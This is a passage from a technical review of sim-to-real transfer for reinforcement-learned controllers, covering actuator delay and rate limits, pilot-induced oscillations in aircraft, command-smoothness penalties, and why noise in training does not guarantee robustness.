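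This is stronger evidence that the actuator model matters than the Minitaur comparison, in which Tan and colleagues changed the motor model and the latency together. It still doesn't show which part of the actuator matters most, because the ideal model leaves out delay, lag, the spring and the torque limits all at once. Hwangbo and colleagues suspect the delays. The analytical model's failure suggests that adding roughly the right delay is not enough for this type of actuator. Its spring makes the response time depend on the size of the movement, so no single delay is right for every command.

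A learned actuator model is not always necessary. Tan and colleagues used an analytical model to transfer policies to Minitaur, whose motors drive its legs directly, without gears or springs. Using a separate network for each joint assumes that the actuators do not affect one another. Hwangbo and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail for hydraulic actuators that share a pressure supply.

### Separating delay from inertia and damping

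If the simulated joint responds too quickly, the cause could be a missing delay, too little inertia or too little damping, and adjusting the wrong one may fit a single test movement while making others worse. A frequency response separates them. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, applied a torque containing frequencies from 0.1 to 100 hertz to the actuator of a robot leg and measured the resulting velocity. Their model has an inertia J, a damping B and a delay T_d. At a frequency of ω radians per second, it predicts

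velocity / torque = 1 / √(B² + (Jω)²)

phase lag = arctan(Jω / B) + ωT_d

Hong and colleagues found J = 0.0162 kg·m², B = 0.0972 N·m·s/rad and T_d = 3 milliseconds. The table shows what these values imply.

| Frequency | Velocity per unit of torque (rad/s per N·m) | Phase lag from inertia and damping | Phase lag from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 10.2 | 6° | 0.1° |
| 1 Hz | 7.1 | 46° | 1° |
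| 10 Hz | 0.98 | 85° | 11° |
| 100 Hz | 0.098 | 89° | 108° |

At the lowest frequency, damping almost entirely determines the velocity, so the response there gives the damping B. At the highest frequency, inertia determines the velocity, so the response there gives the inertia J. The delay has no effect on the size of the response, but it does affect the phase. Inertia and damping together form a first-order lag, whose phase lag never exceeds 90 degrees, while the phase lag of a delay keeps growing with frequency. Subtracting the phase lag caused by inertia and damping from the measured total leaves the part caused by the delay.

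A very short additional lag would be harder to detect. If the motor current had a time constant of 1 millisecond, its phase lag at 50 hertz would differ from that of a 1-millisecond delay by less than a degree, and the response would shrink by only about 5 percent. The measured 3 milliseconds may therefore include some electrical lag, but the difference would hardly affect a walking policy. Saturation and rate limits don't appear if the test torque is too small to reach them. An engineer can look for them by repeating the test with larger torques and checking whether the response still grows in proportion to the torque.

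The measurement also revealed an error in how the simulator distributed inertia. In this leg, a linkage connects the knee to a motor at the hip, but the simulator treats the leg as a chain with one motor at each joint. When the real leg swings from the hip with its knee held at a fixed angle, both motors turn. The chain model includes only one motor's inertia, and adding the other's raised the simulated hip inertia by 40 percent.

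After correcting this and the inertia of the linkage, Hong and colleagues reduced the simulator's error in joint position by 81 percent in a test with the leg in the air. They then trained policies to walk in a circle. Over five laps with each policy, the average difference between simulated and real speed fell from 17.3 to 9.9 percent of the commanded speed. Every version of the simulator included the same 3-millisecond delay, so the improvement came from correcting inertia and damping. In another test, the robot pitched its body back and forth with one foot on a force plate. Every version reproduced the motion closely, but the corrections reduced the error in contact force from 27 newtons to about 10.

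### Choices for a hydraulic forestry machine

Hydraulic actuators can take tenths of a second to respond, and those that share a pump affect each other. In *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning*, Wiberg, Wallin and colleagues (2023) trained policies to drive a six-wheeled forestry machine with an adjustable suspension at each wheel. They modelled the actuators as motors and sliding joints with limits on force and speed, without simulating hydraulic pressure and flow. They then tuned some 50 parameters of the vehicle by hand until its simulated responses resembled the real ones. The suspension had separate speed limits for extending and contracting, which act as rate limits on its position.

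The researchers added delay and noise during training:

| Quantity | Treatment in training |
|---|---|
| Throttle delay | 0.2 to 0.7 s |
| Steering delay | 0.2 to 0.5 s |
| Suspension delay | 0.1 to 0.2 s |
| Vehicle position | white noise, σ = 0.005 m |
| Horizontal velocity | white noise, σ = 0.075 m/s |
| Vertical velocity | white noise, σ = 0.025 m/s |
| Heading | white noise, σ = 0.005 rad |
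| Terrain height | white noise, σ = 4.5 cm |
| Suspension forces | no added noise, because the simulated forces were already noisy |
| Suspension position, roll and pitch | no noise |

The delay ranges come from measurements on the machine. The simulator drew new delays for each episode and held them constant throughout, although the real delays depend on what the other actuators are doing. The policy received its eight most recent observations, each with the previous command. At 10 control steps a second, this history covers the longest delay. None of the noise included a bias.

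The real control loop ran at 8 hertz, the rate of the satellite-positioning receiver, so each command lasted 25 percent longer than in training. The software averaged the faster sensors' readings between position updates, which made them about 60 milliseconds old on average. The list of simulated delays does not include this delay.

Wiberg and colleagues tested four policies on the real machine. Policy A trained without delay or noise. Policy B did too, but with a penalty for abrupt changes in its commands. Policies C1 and C2 trained with the penalty, the delays and the noise, and C2 trained further on rough ground. On level ground, C2 reached all three targets 25 metres away, C1 reached two and B reached one. A positioning error made two of Policy A's three runs unusable. C2 also drove over a ramp that required it to adjust the suspension.

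Three runs per policy are too few to rank B and C1, and the C policies differ from B in both delay and noise. The simulations help separate these two effects. Adding delay clearly reduced the scores of policies trained without it, while adding noise made little difference to any policy.

Policy A had the best scores in simulation, even with the delays and noise included, but its performance dropped sharply on the machine. It switched the throttle rapidly between extremes, and the researchers could hear the hydraulic motors struggling to build up and release pressure. The simulator does not model hydraulic pressure, so its actuators could respond smoothly to the same commands. The penalty on abrupt changes probably helped the other policies by keeping them away from commands that the actuator model simulated least accurately.

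## What happens when a learned controller meets actuator limits it was not trained with?

A rate limit hardly affects small commands, so a policy trained without one can work well on hardware until a gust or a stumble requires a large correction. The actuator then lags behind the command, which acts like a delay in the feedback loop that appears only during large corrections.

### How a rate limit adds phase lag

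Suppose a controller commands a control surface to swing back and forth in a sine wave of amplitude A and frequency ω, in radians per second. If the surface's maximum rate R is too low, it moves at full speed all the time, first one way and then the other, and its angle traces a triangle wave. A quarter of a period lasts π/(2ω) seconds. In that time the surface travels from the centre to its furthest point, so

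surface amplitude = πR/(2ω)

The surface always moves towards the current command, so it doesn't turn round when the command does. It keeps going until the command, already on its way back, passes the surface's position. If this happens at an angle φ after the command's peak, the command has by then fallen to A cos φ. Therefore

A cos φ = πR/(2ω)

φ = arccos(πR/(2ωA))

Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, derive the same formula for a limiter with no other dynamics. At a rate limit of 60 degrees per second and a frequency of 1 hertz, a quarter of a period lasts 0.25 seconds, so in the fully saturated case the surface moves at most 15 degrees from the centre.

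| Amplitude of the command | Amplitude of the surface | Added phase lag | Equivalent delay at 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 5° | none | none |
| 20° | 15° | 41° | 115 ms |
| 25° | 15° | 53° | 148 ms |
| 30° | 15° | 60° | 167 ms |

At 1 hertz, a command first reaches the rate limit at an amplitude of 9.5 degrees, and the motion becomes a full triangle wave at about 17.8 degrees. Between those amplitudes, the surface moves at full speed for only part of each cycle.

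If the loop crosses over at 1 hertz with a phase margin of 45 degrees, the lag added by a 20-degree command uses up nearly all of the margin, and the lag from a 25-degree command exceeds it. A test with 5-degree commands would show no added lag. The effect reinforces itself because a growing oscillation leads to larger commands, which add more lag.

The surface also moves less than commanded, which lowers the loop gain. This can offset some of the lost margin on a naturally stable machine, but an unstable machine needs a minimum feedback gain to stay stable, so the lower gain can also destabilize it. Klyde and Mitchell consider the phase lag the dominant effect.

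### Aircraft that reached their rate limits

The best-documented cases come from piloted aircraft. In a *pilot-induced oscillation*, the pilot's corrections take effect so late that they amplify the motion the pilot is trying to stop. Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, identifies rate limiting as the main source of this threat in fly-by-wire aircraft, where a computer passes the pilot's commands to the control surfaces.

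On its first flight, an unpowered glide on 8 June 1959, the X-15 research aircraft pitched up and down about once every two seconds as the pilot flared for landing. The horizontal stabiliser could move at only 15 degrees per second, and its recorded angle was a triangle wave. Klyde and Mitchell applied several standard linear criteria to data for the aircraft, and none predicted the oscillation. According to the formula, a stabiliser command of 4 degrees at that frequency adds no lag, one of 9 degrees adds about 38 degrees of lag, and one of 15 degrees adds 62.

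*Effect of Actuator Saturation on Pilot-Induced Oscillation* (Nguyen, Lowenberg and Neild, 2021) studies a model of the X-15 in which the pilot reacts in proportion to the pitch error. Without a rate limit, the model stays stable until the pilot reacts 7.1 times as strongly as in the baseline. With the real rate limit, a lasting oscillation becomes possible at 2.4 times the baseline. Between these two values, small disturbances die out, but a large enough one starts an oscillation that does not stop. A controller in this range would therefore pass every test that used only small disturbances. A faster actuator left the threshold at 2.4 but increased the disturbance needed to start the oscillation.

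Interest in the problem revived after accidents with two fighters. One was the YF-22, a prototype of the American F-22, which crashed in 1992 after a severe pilot-induced oscillation. Klyde and Mitchell link the accident to rate saturation, as does *Flight Control System Design with Rate Saturating Actuators* (Hess and Snell, 1997).

Sources differ on which crashes of the Swedish JAS 39 Gripen they link to rate limiting. A prototype crashed on landing at Linköping on 2 February 1989, and a production aircraft crashed during a display over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. Both crashes involved pilot-induced oscillations, and the same pilot survived both. A third Gripen crashed into Lake Vänern on 20 September 1999, and its pilot ejected safely. Klyde and Mitchell connect rate limiting with the loss of two Gripens, evidently those of 1989 and 1993, while Nguyen and colleagues name the crashes of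 1993 and 1999. Hess and Snell mention only the 1993 crash and qualify the link with "possibly".

The evidence is therefore strongest for the 1993 crash. Swedish investigators blamed the 1999 crash on an interaction between another aircraft's wake and the design of the Gripen's control laws. After the Gripen left the wake, its control surfaces needed time to return towards neutral, and meanwhile the nose pitched up until the aircraft stalled. A rate limit could have contributed, but this sequence does not show that it caused the crash.

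### Why the same limit can be harmless or dangerous

In 1997, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School varied the elevator's rate limit from 10 to 157 degrees per second in a project called HAVE LIMITS, whose results Klyde and Mitchell describe. Three pilots flew an aircraft whose computer could imitate the handling of others. Two of the imitated aircraft had the same dynamics as long as the elevator could keep up, but one was naturally stable, while the other was highly unstable and depended on automatic feedback.

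No pilot reported an oscillation in the stable aircraft, even with the limit at 10 degrees per second. A limit of 30 degrees per second slightly improved its ratings because it softened an abrupt response. In the unstable aircraft, every reduction in the limit led to at least one growing oscillation. In one run at 20 degrees per second, the safety pilot had to take over after about 15 seconds.

Recordings of normal flight would not have shown the danger. With the elevator's rate limit at 157 degrees per second, the unstable aircraft's elevator moved at less than 20 degrees per second for over 90 percent of a 20-second recording. It needed higher speeds only briefly, but without them the aircraft became uncontrollable. Quadcopters and two-legged robots resemble this aircraft because they fall over without feedback.

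How aggressively the aircraft is controlled also matters. In a later ground simulation, seven pilots flew the unstable aircraft with a rate limit of 20 degrees per second. Six experienced growing oscillations. The seventh, who controlled the aircraft least aggressively, flew it twice and never reached the limit. Learned policies probably differ in the same way, so two policies with equal scores in a simulator without rate limits could behave very differently on hardware.

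### Saab's limiter

Saab changed the Gripen's software in response to the accidents. *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft* (Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson, 1996) reports that the flight control system typically provides a phase margin of 45 degrees. Software limiters limit how fast the commands change before they reach the hydraulic actuators, so the actuators never saturate. However, an ordinary software limiter adds the same phase lag as a saturated actuator, because its output also keeps moving towards the old command after the command has reversed.

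Saab's limiter feeds back a low-pass-filtered signal so that its output reverses almost as soon as its input does. A bypass lets fast components of the command skip this compensation. The filter adds some delay, but Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson report a drastic improvement in stability margins. After simulation and flight tests, Saab qualified the limiter for production aircraft.

Hess and Snell achieve a similar effect with a simpler limiter, which follows changes in the command instead of the command itself. In discrete time it is

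new output = output + clip(command − previous command, −RΔt, +RΔt)

An ordinary rate limiter clips the difference between the command and the output. With Hess and Snell's version, the output reverses as soon as the command does. In their simulated example, heavy rate limiting added 0.55 seconds of delay with an ordinary limiter and 0.12 seconds with theirs. But with their version the output no longer catches up with the command after saturation, so the controller has to remove the remaining error by other means.

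A real actuator usually behaves like the ordinary limiter, so a simulator that clips the change in the command and treats the result as the actuator's position would have the correct maximum speed but far too little phase lag.

### Why simulation rewards abrupt commands

Most rewards penalise the error at every step, so they favour a policy that removes it quickly. The fastest way to move an object and stop it is often to apply full power in one direction and then full power in the other, which engineers call *bang-bang control*.

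A cart that can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s² can travel 1 metre and stop in 2 seconds if it accelerates fully for the first half and brakes fully for the second. If the force instead varies smoothly as a sine wave with the same peak, the trip takes 2.5 seconds. In a simulator where the force can reverse instantly, the abrupt method carries no penalty unless the developer adds one.

On a real cart, the force might need 0.2 seconds to swing from full forward to full reverse. If the policy still commands the reversal at the halfway point, the cart travels about 21 centimetres before the braking force reaches its maximum, and it overshoots the target by the same distance. A policy trained with the rate limit would learn to start braking earlier. On the forestry machine, the throttle commands from Wiberg and colleagues' Policy A jumped between extremes, which fits this pattern.

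Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) report a related problem in *The Open Ant*, with a small four-legged robot they built to resemble a popular simulated benchmark. In early experiments, for which they give no figures, policies learned to move forward in simulation by rapidly jittering the robot's feet. This earned a high reward, but the same commands did not move the real robot forward.

Lupu and colleagues describe the behaviour as a bang-bang strategy that exploited errors in the simulator. To reproduce it, they sent rapid commands to the simulated motors and checked whether the robot slid. They then adjusted the softness and damping of the simulated foot contact until the sliding stopped. Because the simulated joints also reacted too stiffly to small errors, they added a time constant of 0.12 seconds to the motor model. If this acts as a first-order lag, it reduces the amplitude of a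 4-hertz vibration to about 30 percent and that of a 1-hertz stride to 80 percent.

The researchers did not report the two changes separately. The feet slid because of the contact model, so the missing motor lag was probably not the main error, although it would have made the jitter easier to produce. Lupu and colleagues later ran ten simulation-trained policies on the robot, and all walked in the right direction. The policy that scored best in simulation came sixth on the robot, so simulation scores were still an unreliable way to rank policies.

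### An aircraft whose control surfaces move instantly

A simulator can include actuator saturation and still allow abrupt commands. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario*, Sayyed, Konar and Sinha (2026) trained a policy to bring a simulated F-18 research aircraft out of a flat spin. According to the abstract, the model includes "actuator saturation and rate coupling". The rates appear to be the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw rates, which influence one another. The equations clip the elevator to between −25 and 10 degrees, the ailerons to ±25 degrees and the rudder to ±30 degrees, but include no actuator rate limit or lag.

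The simulated rudder can swing through its full 60 degrees in one 0.01-second time step, a speed of 6,000 degrees per second. The fighter model that Hess and Snell use limits the rudder to 100 degrees per second, so the same swing takes 0.6 seconds. In that time, an aircraft turning at the spin's initial yaw rate of about 84 degrees per second would turn about 50 degrees. The reward subtracts the squares of the commands, which discourages large deflections but not sudden changes.

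The policy stopped the simulated spin and stabilised the aircraft's angle of attack. Sayyed and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can produce "dynamically feasible manoeuvres", but their model limits only how far the control surfaces can move, not how fast. The missing rate limit may not matter much while the policy holds the surfaces against the spin for several seconds, but it could matter more once the spin has slowed and the policy has to make quick corrections in both directions.

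### A policy that commands more than the elevator can deliver

In *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, Dally and van Kampen (2022) tested a controller with a tighter limit on elevator deflection than it had in training. They trained it on a simulated Cessna Citation business jet, modeling the actuators with a low-pass filter and saturation limits. The elevator could originally move between −20.05 and 14.90 degrees, but ten seconds into a test flight they limited it to ±2.5 degrees.

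Although the policy had trained only with the elevator's full range, it kept the jet stable and on its planned path. The jet's maximum pitch rate was about half its normal value. The test was a gentle climb, so losing most of the elevator's travel did little harm. A manoeuvre that needed large deflections would have been a harder test.

Dally and van Kampen also trained a second policy with the reduced range from the start, and it performed worse. It commanded elevator angles beyond that range for more than 10 seconds, and the altitude error was twice as large as on the undamaged aircraft, although the jet eventually completed its climb. This doesn't show that training with the limit does harm, because the second policy had to begin a climb with the elevator already restricted, which Dally and van Kampen consider a harder task.

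The controller issues excessive commands because the reward does not directly discourage them. The reward depends only on tracking errors, and a command of 8 degrees has the same immediate effect as one of 2.5 degrees.

A command beyond the actuator's limit can delay the response when the policy later reverses. Every hundredth of a second, this policy adds a small increment to its previous elevator command, at most one hundredth of the actuator's original limits. If the command has built up to 8 degrees nose-up, the policy can reduce it by only about 15 degrees per second, so the elevator stays at its stop for nearly 0.4 seconds after the policy begins to reverse. Control engineers call this *windup*. One remedy is to clip the stored command at the actuator's real limit so that a reversal takes effect at once, but this requires knowing that the limit has changed.

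### A boat trained without a rate limit

*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) provides the most direct test of a missing rate limit. Researchers trained policies to control an unmanned boat that collects floating waste, leaving individual effects out of training, and then tested the policies in simulation and on the water.

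When the controller was trained without the rate limit, the boat's excess rotation, a measure of unnecessary turning, rose from about 0.2 radians (11 degrees) to more than 2.2 in simulation and 2.15 in the field (both over 120 degrees). A normalised measure of energy use roughly doubled, from 32 to more than 60. A modest delay in the boat's position estimate had no significant effect alone, but with the rate limit also missing from training, the boat's path oscillated visibly.

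Because the simulation closely matched the field results, a developer could have found this failure without launching the boat. The match also makes the rate limit a more convincing cause than some other difference between the simulator and the water. The researchers note that rate limits are hard to model for proprietary actuators and that a boat's high inertia can mask them.

Experiments like this seem to be rare. The boat study compares training with and without a limit, but it does not show how much error in the assumed limit a policy can tolerate. The Open Ant, F-18 and Cessna studies did not vary a rate limit between training and test. There appears to be no equivalent for learned controllers of HAVE LIMITS, which tested the same aircraft at seven different limits. Such a series would take few resources to run in simulation and would show whether performance declines gradually or collapses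 at some threshold, as the X-15 model suggests it might.

Other studies support the general point but change several actuator properties at once. *DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties* (2026) reports that training with actuation constraints significantly improved a wheeled robot's performance after the policy was transferred to a more detailed simulator. In *KlaskTron* (2026), researchers recorded 12.5 minutes of a robot's motion and trained a neural network to predict its actual velocity from past commands and velocities. The network learned which accelerations the motors could not reach. Policies trained with this model worked on the robot without further training, while policies trained with ideal actuators and randomised parameters failed. Because the network also learned the robot's latency, the result does not isolate the effect of the limits.

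### Penalising changes in the command

One remedy is to make the policy's commands smoother, so that the actuator rarely reaches its limit. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mysore and colleagues propose a method called CAPS, for Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness. It subtracts two penalties from the usual training objective J:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T × L_T − λ_S × L_S

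The temporal penalty L_T measures how much the policy's command changes from one step to the next. The spatial penalty L_S measures how much the command changes when the training program adds a small random error to the observation. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of each penalty. Mysore and colleagues expected the temporal penalty to be enough where the simulator is accurate, and the spatial penalty to help with transfer to hardware.

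According to *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (2023), CAPS significantly improved smoothness and power consumption on a quadcopter. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the temporal penalty contributed much more to smoothness than the spatial one in the original CAPS experiments. A policy can produce smooth commands in simulation and still react badly to conditions that the simulator lacks, so these results are consistent with the expectation about transfer.

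The effect of the penalty depends on how it measures change. The version of CAPS in *L2C2* (2022) uses half the squared difference between successive commands. A single 20-degree jump therefore adds 200 to the penalty, while twenty 1-degree steps add only 10 in total. This strongly favors spreading a large movement over many steps. If the penalty used the absolute difference instead, both movements would add 20.

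A penalty on command changes does not encode the actuator's limits. At 50 commands a second, an actuator limited to 60 degrees per second can follow a change of 1.2 degrees per step but not one of 1.3, yet the two are penalised almost equally. If the penalty's weight is too small, the policy will still exceed the limit when correcting a large error outweighs the penalty. If the weight is too large, the policy responds sluggishly, and *L2C2* warns that excessive regularisation may prevent it from learning the best behaviour.

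### Constraining changes in the command

*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (Li and van Kampen, 2025) derives the allowed change in action per step from the actuator's rate limit and lets the learning algorithm adjust the penalty weight. The weight increases while changes exceed the allowed size and decreases once they stay within it, so the developer doesn't have to tune it by hand. The controller also learns during flight instead of only beforehand.

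Li and van Kampen combine the constraint with a low-pass filter that is active during training. They cite earlier work in which filtering a trained policy's commands caused oscillations that did not die out. Like a rate limit, a filter added after training introduces phase lag that the policy was not trained with.

In simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion, the method produced smoother commands, better tracking and less oscillation than the same kind of controller without these additions. The simulations assume that the controller receives the complete state without noise, which is an important simplification because noisy readings are one of the main causes of rapid commands on real machines. The method adjusts a penalty, which encourages the controller to respect the limit but does not guarantee that every command will.

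Guaranteeing that commands stay within an actuator limit requires building the limit into the policy's output. Dally and van Kampen's controller does this in a simple way, by outputting increments to the command instead of the command itself. They chose increments because direct commands were noisy, but increments also mean that the elevator command can never change faster than about 20 degrees per second in one direction and 15 in the other. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (2026) develops a more general method, which gives each joint its own maximum change and enforces it at every step.

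If the built-in limit is no higher than the actuator's real one, the actuator can keep up with every command. The machine still moves no faster than the hardware allows, but the policy trains with this restriction and can learn to act earlier. The actuator may fall behind if it slows down in use, for example because hydraulic pressure drops.

Limiting the wrong quantity can also cause failure. If the elevator and aileron commands on an aircraft with elevons may each change by 60 degrees per second, one elevon may have to move at 120 degrees per second to follow both. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar overload on the Gripen, where simultaneous pitch and roll demands saturated the elevons. The rate limit has to apply to each physical surface, as the angle limits do on the Skywalker X8.

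Engineers can also change the hardware's response instead of the policy. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) adds a layer of control software that makes each real joint follow the simple second-order response assumed in training. This can hide friction, backlash and some delay from the policy. It cannot raise the real joint's speed and torque limits, so the response chosen for training has to stay within them.

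## Does adding noise in training protect against effects the simulator lacks?

In the Minitaur experiment, controllers trained with strong random pushes but without latency performed poorly on the robot. This is evidence against the idea that a policy trained with enough noise will also tolerate effects that the simulator leaves out. Developers often hope it will, because adding random errors to observations takes one line of code, while measuring a robot's delays and actuator limits takes equipment and time.

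A policy that tolerates a lot of noise can still fail with a small delay. In *SONIC-K1*, Kolesnichenko, Cardenas and Kim (2026) trained a small humanoid, the Booster K1, to copy recorded human movements. They simulated no delay during training, then tested the policy in a second simulator with 200 movements per setting. With the observation noise tripled, the robot stayed upright in at least 98 percent of the tests. It stayed upright in 98.5 percent with a delay of 20 milliseconds, but in only 56 percent with 40 milliseconds, which is one control step longer because the policy runs 50 times a second.

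Kolesnichenko and colleagues then trained the policy further with random delays of up to 40 milliseconds, the real robot's lower torque limits, joint controller gains varied by 10 percent, and a penalty for torques near the limit. They tested both versions on 1,985 movements with noise, the real torque limits and 40 milliseconds of delay. The original policy completed 76.7 percent of the movements and the retrained one 96.6 percent. The original scored higher here than in the first test, which used only 200 of these movements and a different definition of success. The retrained policy also stopped the leg shaking that the original had caused on the real robot. Because all four changes were made together, the delay may not account for all of the improvement.

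*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) reports a similar contrast between controllers for a simulated multicopter, tested under wind, sensor noise, incorrect mass and actuator strength, and delay. The controllers differed most under delay, whether alone or combined with the other errors. With a 60-millisecond delay, an ordinary learned controller stayed safe in 2 percent of runs, while two controllers restricted to a library of certified feedback laws stayed safe in all of them. None of the controllers did so with a 100-millisecond delay.

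### Noise from outside, errors inside the loop

In a linear loop, doubling the noise doubles the motion it causes, but no amount of noise makes a stable loop unstable. Whether an error dies out or grows depends on how the loop responds to its own past output. Noise doesn't change that response, but a delay, a stronger motor or a slow actuator does, and so can make the loop unstable.

Noise can still affect robustness indirectly, by changing which controller scores best in training. Suppose a cart should stay at a mark. At each step a random disturbance w moves it, a sensor reads its position with a random error v, and the controller moves it back by a fraction K of the reading:

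new position = position − K × (position + v) + w

Engineers call w *process noise*. Gusts and pushes are examples. The K that keeps the cart closest to the mark on average comes from the same formula as the earlier Kalman gain, with the process noise as the random step. The table gives this K for training without delay, and the largest whole number of delay steps the resulting loop can have and stay stable.

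| Variance of process noise | Variance of sensor noise | Best K | Delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 1 step |
| 1 | 9 | 0.282 | 5 steps |
| 9 | 9 | 0.618 | 1 step |

With a perfect sensor, the best controller removes the whole error at once, however strong the disturbances are. With one step of delay, that controller makes the cart oscillate for ever. Sensor noise favours a weaker reaction, which happens to tolerate more delay. Adding process noise as well cancels this benefit, because stronger disturbances require a stronger reaction.

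For this cart, training with noisy sensor readings gives the controller some tolerance of delay, but training with random pushes does not, which fits the result on Minitaur. The cart has only one state, though, and the sensor measures it directly. If there were a second state that the sensor didn't measure, even training with sensor noise wouldn't guarantee tolerance of delay.

### Doyle's example

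For a linear system, the *linear-quadratic regulator* minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands when the controller receives the complete state without noise. It multiplies each state by a fixed gain. In continuous time, it has a guaranteed phase margin of at least 60 degrees and remains stable if the actuator delivers half the commanded force or more. Sampling weakens these guarantees.

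When the measurements are noisy and cover only part of the state, the best controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state and applies the same fixed gains to the estimate. This combination is the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) regulator. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows by counterexample that it has no guaranteed margin, even though both parts are optimal.

His system is unstable and has two states, of which the sensor measures one. Two numbers define the problem: q, the weight on state errors relative to commands, and σ, the strength of the process noise relative to the sensor noise. The optimal feedback gains are both equal to f, and the optimal filter gains are both equal to d:

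f = 2 + √(4 + q)

d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Now let the actuator deliver m times the commanded force, while the filter still assumes m = 1. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(f × d)

For q = σ = 60, both gains are 10, so a motor 1 percent stronger than the model assumes makes the loop unstable. For q = σ = 9,996, both gains are 102 and the limit is about 0.01 percent. As q and σ approach zero, the limit rises to only 6.25 percent. Doyle points out that strong process noise and a low penalty on commands make the margins worse, although engineers had often used both informally to make designs less sensitive.

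The weakness comes from the model the filter uses to predict the next measurement from each command. If the real motor is stronger than the modeled one, the prediction is wrong by an amount that depends on the command. This makes the estimate wrong, which changes the next command and therefore the next error. Sensor noise and gusts do not depend on the commands, so designing a controller only for them does not ensure that it avoids this feedback.

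The place where process noise enters also matters. In Doyle's example, each disturbance pushes both states equally. If the filter is designed for disturbances that enter at the same point as the command, the effect of stronger noise reverses. For the same system with q = 1, the phase margin rises from about 9 degrees at σ = 1 to about 61 degrees as σ becomes very large. This method, called *loop transfer recovery*, recovers the margins of full-state control, but a fast controller with those margins may still tolerate little delay. The cart with K = 1 has a phase margin of 60 degrees, and one step of delay uses all of it.

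### Learning by trial and error finds the same weakness

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested whether a learned policy has the same problem. They converted Doyle's system to time steps of 0.1 seconds, with a process-noise variance of 1,000 and a sensor-noise variance of 1. Their policy was a small linear controller with two memory values, four adjustable parameters and no explicit model of the system. They ran 100 steps of gradient ascent from each of 30,000 random parameter settings and kept the best result.

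| Controller | Cost (lower is better) | Actuator may be weaker by | Actuator may be stronger by | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 2.0% | 0.07% | 0.070° |
| Found by search | 148,800 | 3.7% | 1.1% | 0.331° |

The learned policy's cost is 8.3 percent higher than the optimal controller's. Its phase margin is almost five times as large, but at a third of a degree it is still useless in practice. The Gripen's flight control system typically provides 45 degrees. Both controllers did well under the noise they were optimised for. In the simulator, the only visible difference between them and robust controllers is their lower cost.

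One might expect stronger process noise in training to help. In this example, as Venkataraman and Seiler report, it makes the margins smaller still.

They propose changing the loop instead. In training, the simulator multiplies the command by a random factor:

delivered command = (1 + δ) × command

Here δ is uniformly distributed between −b and b, so b sets the size of the variation. The researchers tried b = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with 20 training runs at each value. As b increased, the margins grew, but performance without any variation got worse. The developer can therefore use b to trade performance for robustness.

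A random factor succeeds where noise fails because it can make the optimal controller unstable. In the table of margins, that controller is stable only for factors between 0.9802 and 1.0007. With b = 0.1 the factor ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, so about nine draws in ten would make the loop unstable and the cost would grow without limit. Training therefore has to find a different controller. Noise of any strength leaves the optimal controller stable, so its cost rises but stays finite.

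Changing the reward can also help. In Doyle's example, penalizing state errors less gives larger margins. Venkataraman and Seiler warn that this is hard to do well in more complex problems, where the reward may affect the margins in counterintuitive ways.

### The same score, very different margins

Their second example represents an aircraft or robot that bends, with a slow rigid motion at 1 radian per second and a lightly damped vibration at 10. They report its *disk margin*, a number m above 1. The loop stays stable if the actuator's gain changes by any factor from 1/m to m, and also under certain simultaneous changes of gain and phase. This is a stricter test than separate gain and phase margins, because a small change in both together can destabilise a loop that tolerates a large change in either alone.

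The optimal controller has a disk margin of 1.0091, so its guaranteed tolerance for gain error is less than 1 percent. Venkataraman and Seiler trained a simpler policy, with six parameters, 25 times with the gain fixed. The costs ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0085, close to the optimal 0.0072. The disk margins ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31, guaranteeing phase margins of about 0.7 to 15 degrees. Policies that perform almost equally well in simulation can therefore differ in whether they work on a slightly different machine. Training with random gains raised the disk margins here too, but again worsened performance.

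These are linear systems with very small policies. The researchers computed the expected reward and its gradient exactly, by solving equations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning estimates them from noisy simulation runs. They varied the gain, not the delay. A larger disk margin includes some extra phase margin, but how much extra delay that allows depends on the crossover frequency. The examples prove that training with noise gives no general protection, but they do not show how often a neural policy for a real robot ends up with margins this small.

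### When noisy training does help

Training noise helps when it resembles an error on the real machine, as it did in Joshi and colleagues' Crazyflie flights with noisy position readings. This is consistent with Doyle's result, because the error in flight was also noise from outside the loop.

Noise can also help with delay by discouraging strong reactions, as it does for the cart, so other ways of discouraging them should work too. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) supports this by comparing policies for the four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, all trained in the same simulator with the same random variations. The policies trained with a penalty on mechanical power trotted, while the others bounded and used about four times as much energy per metre.

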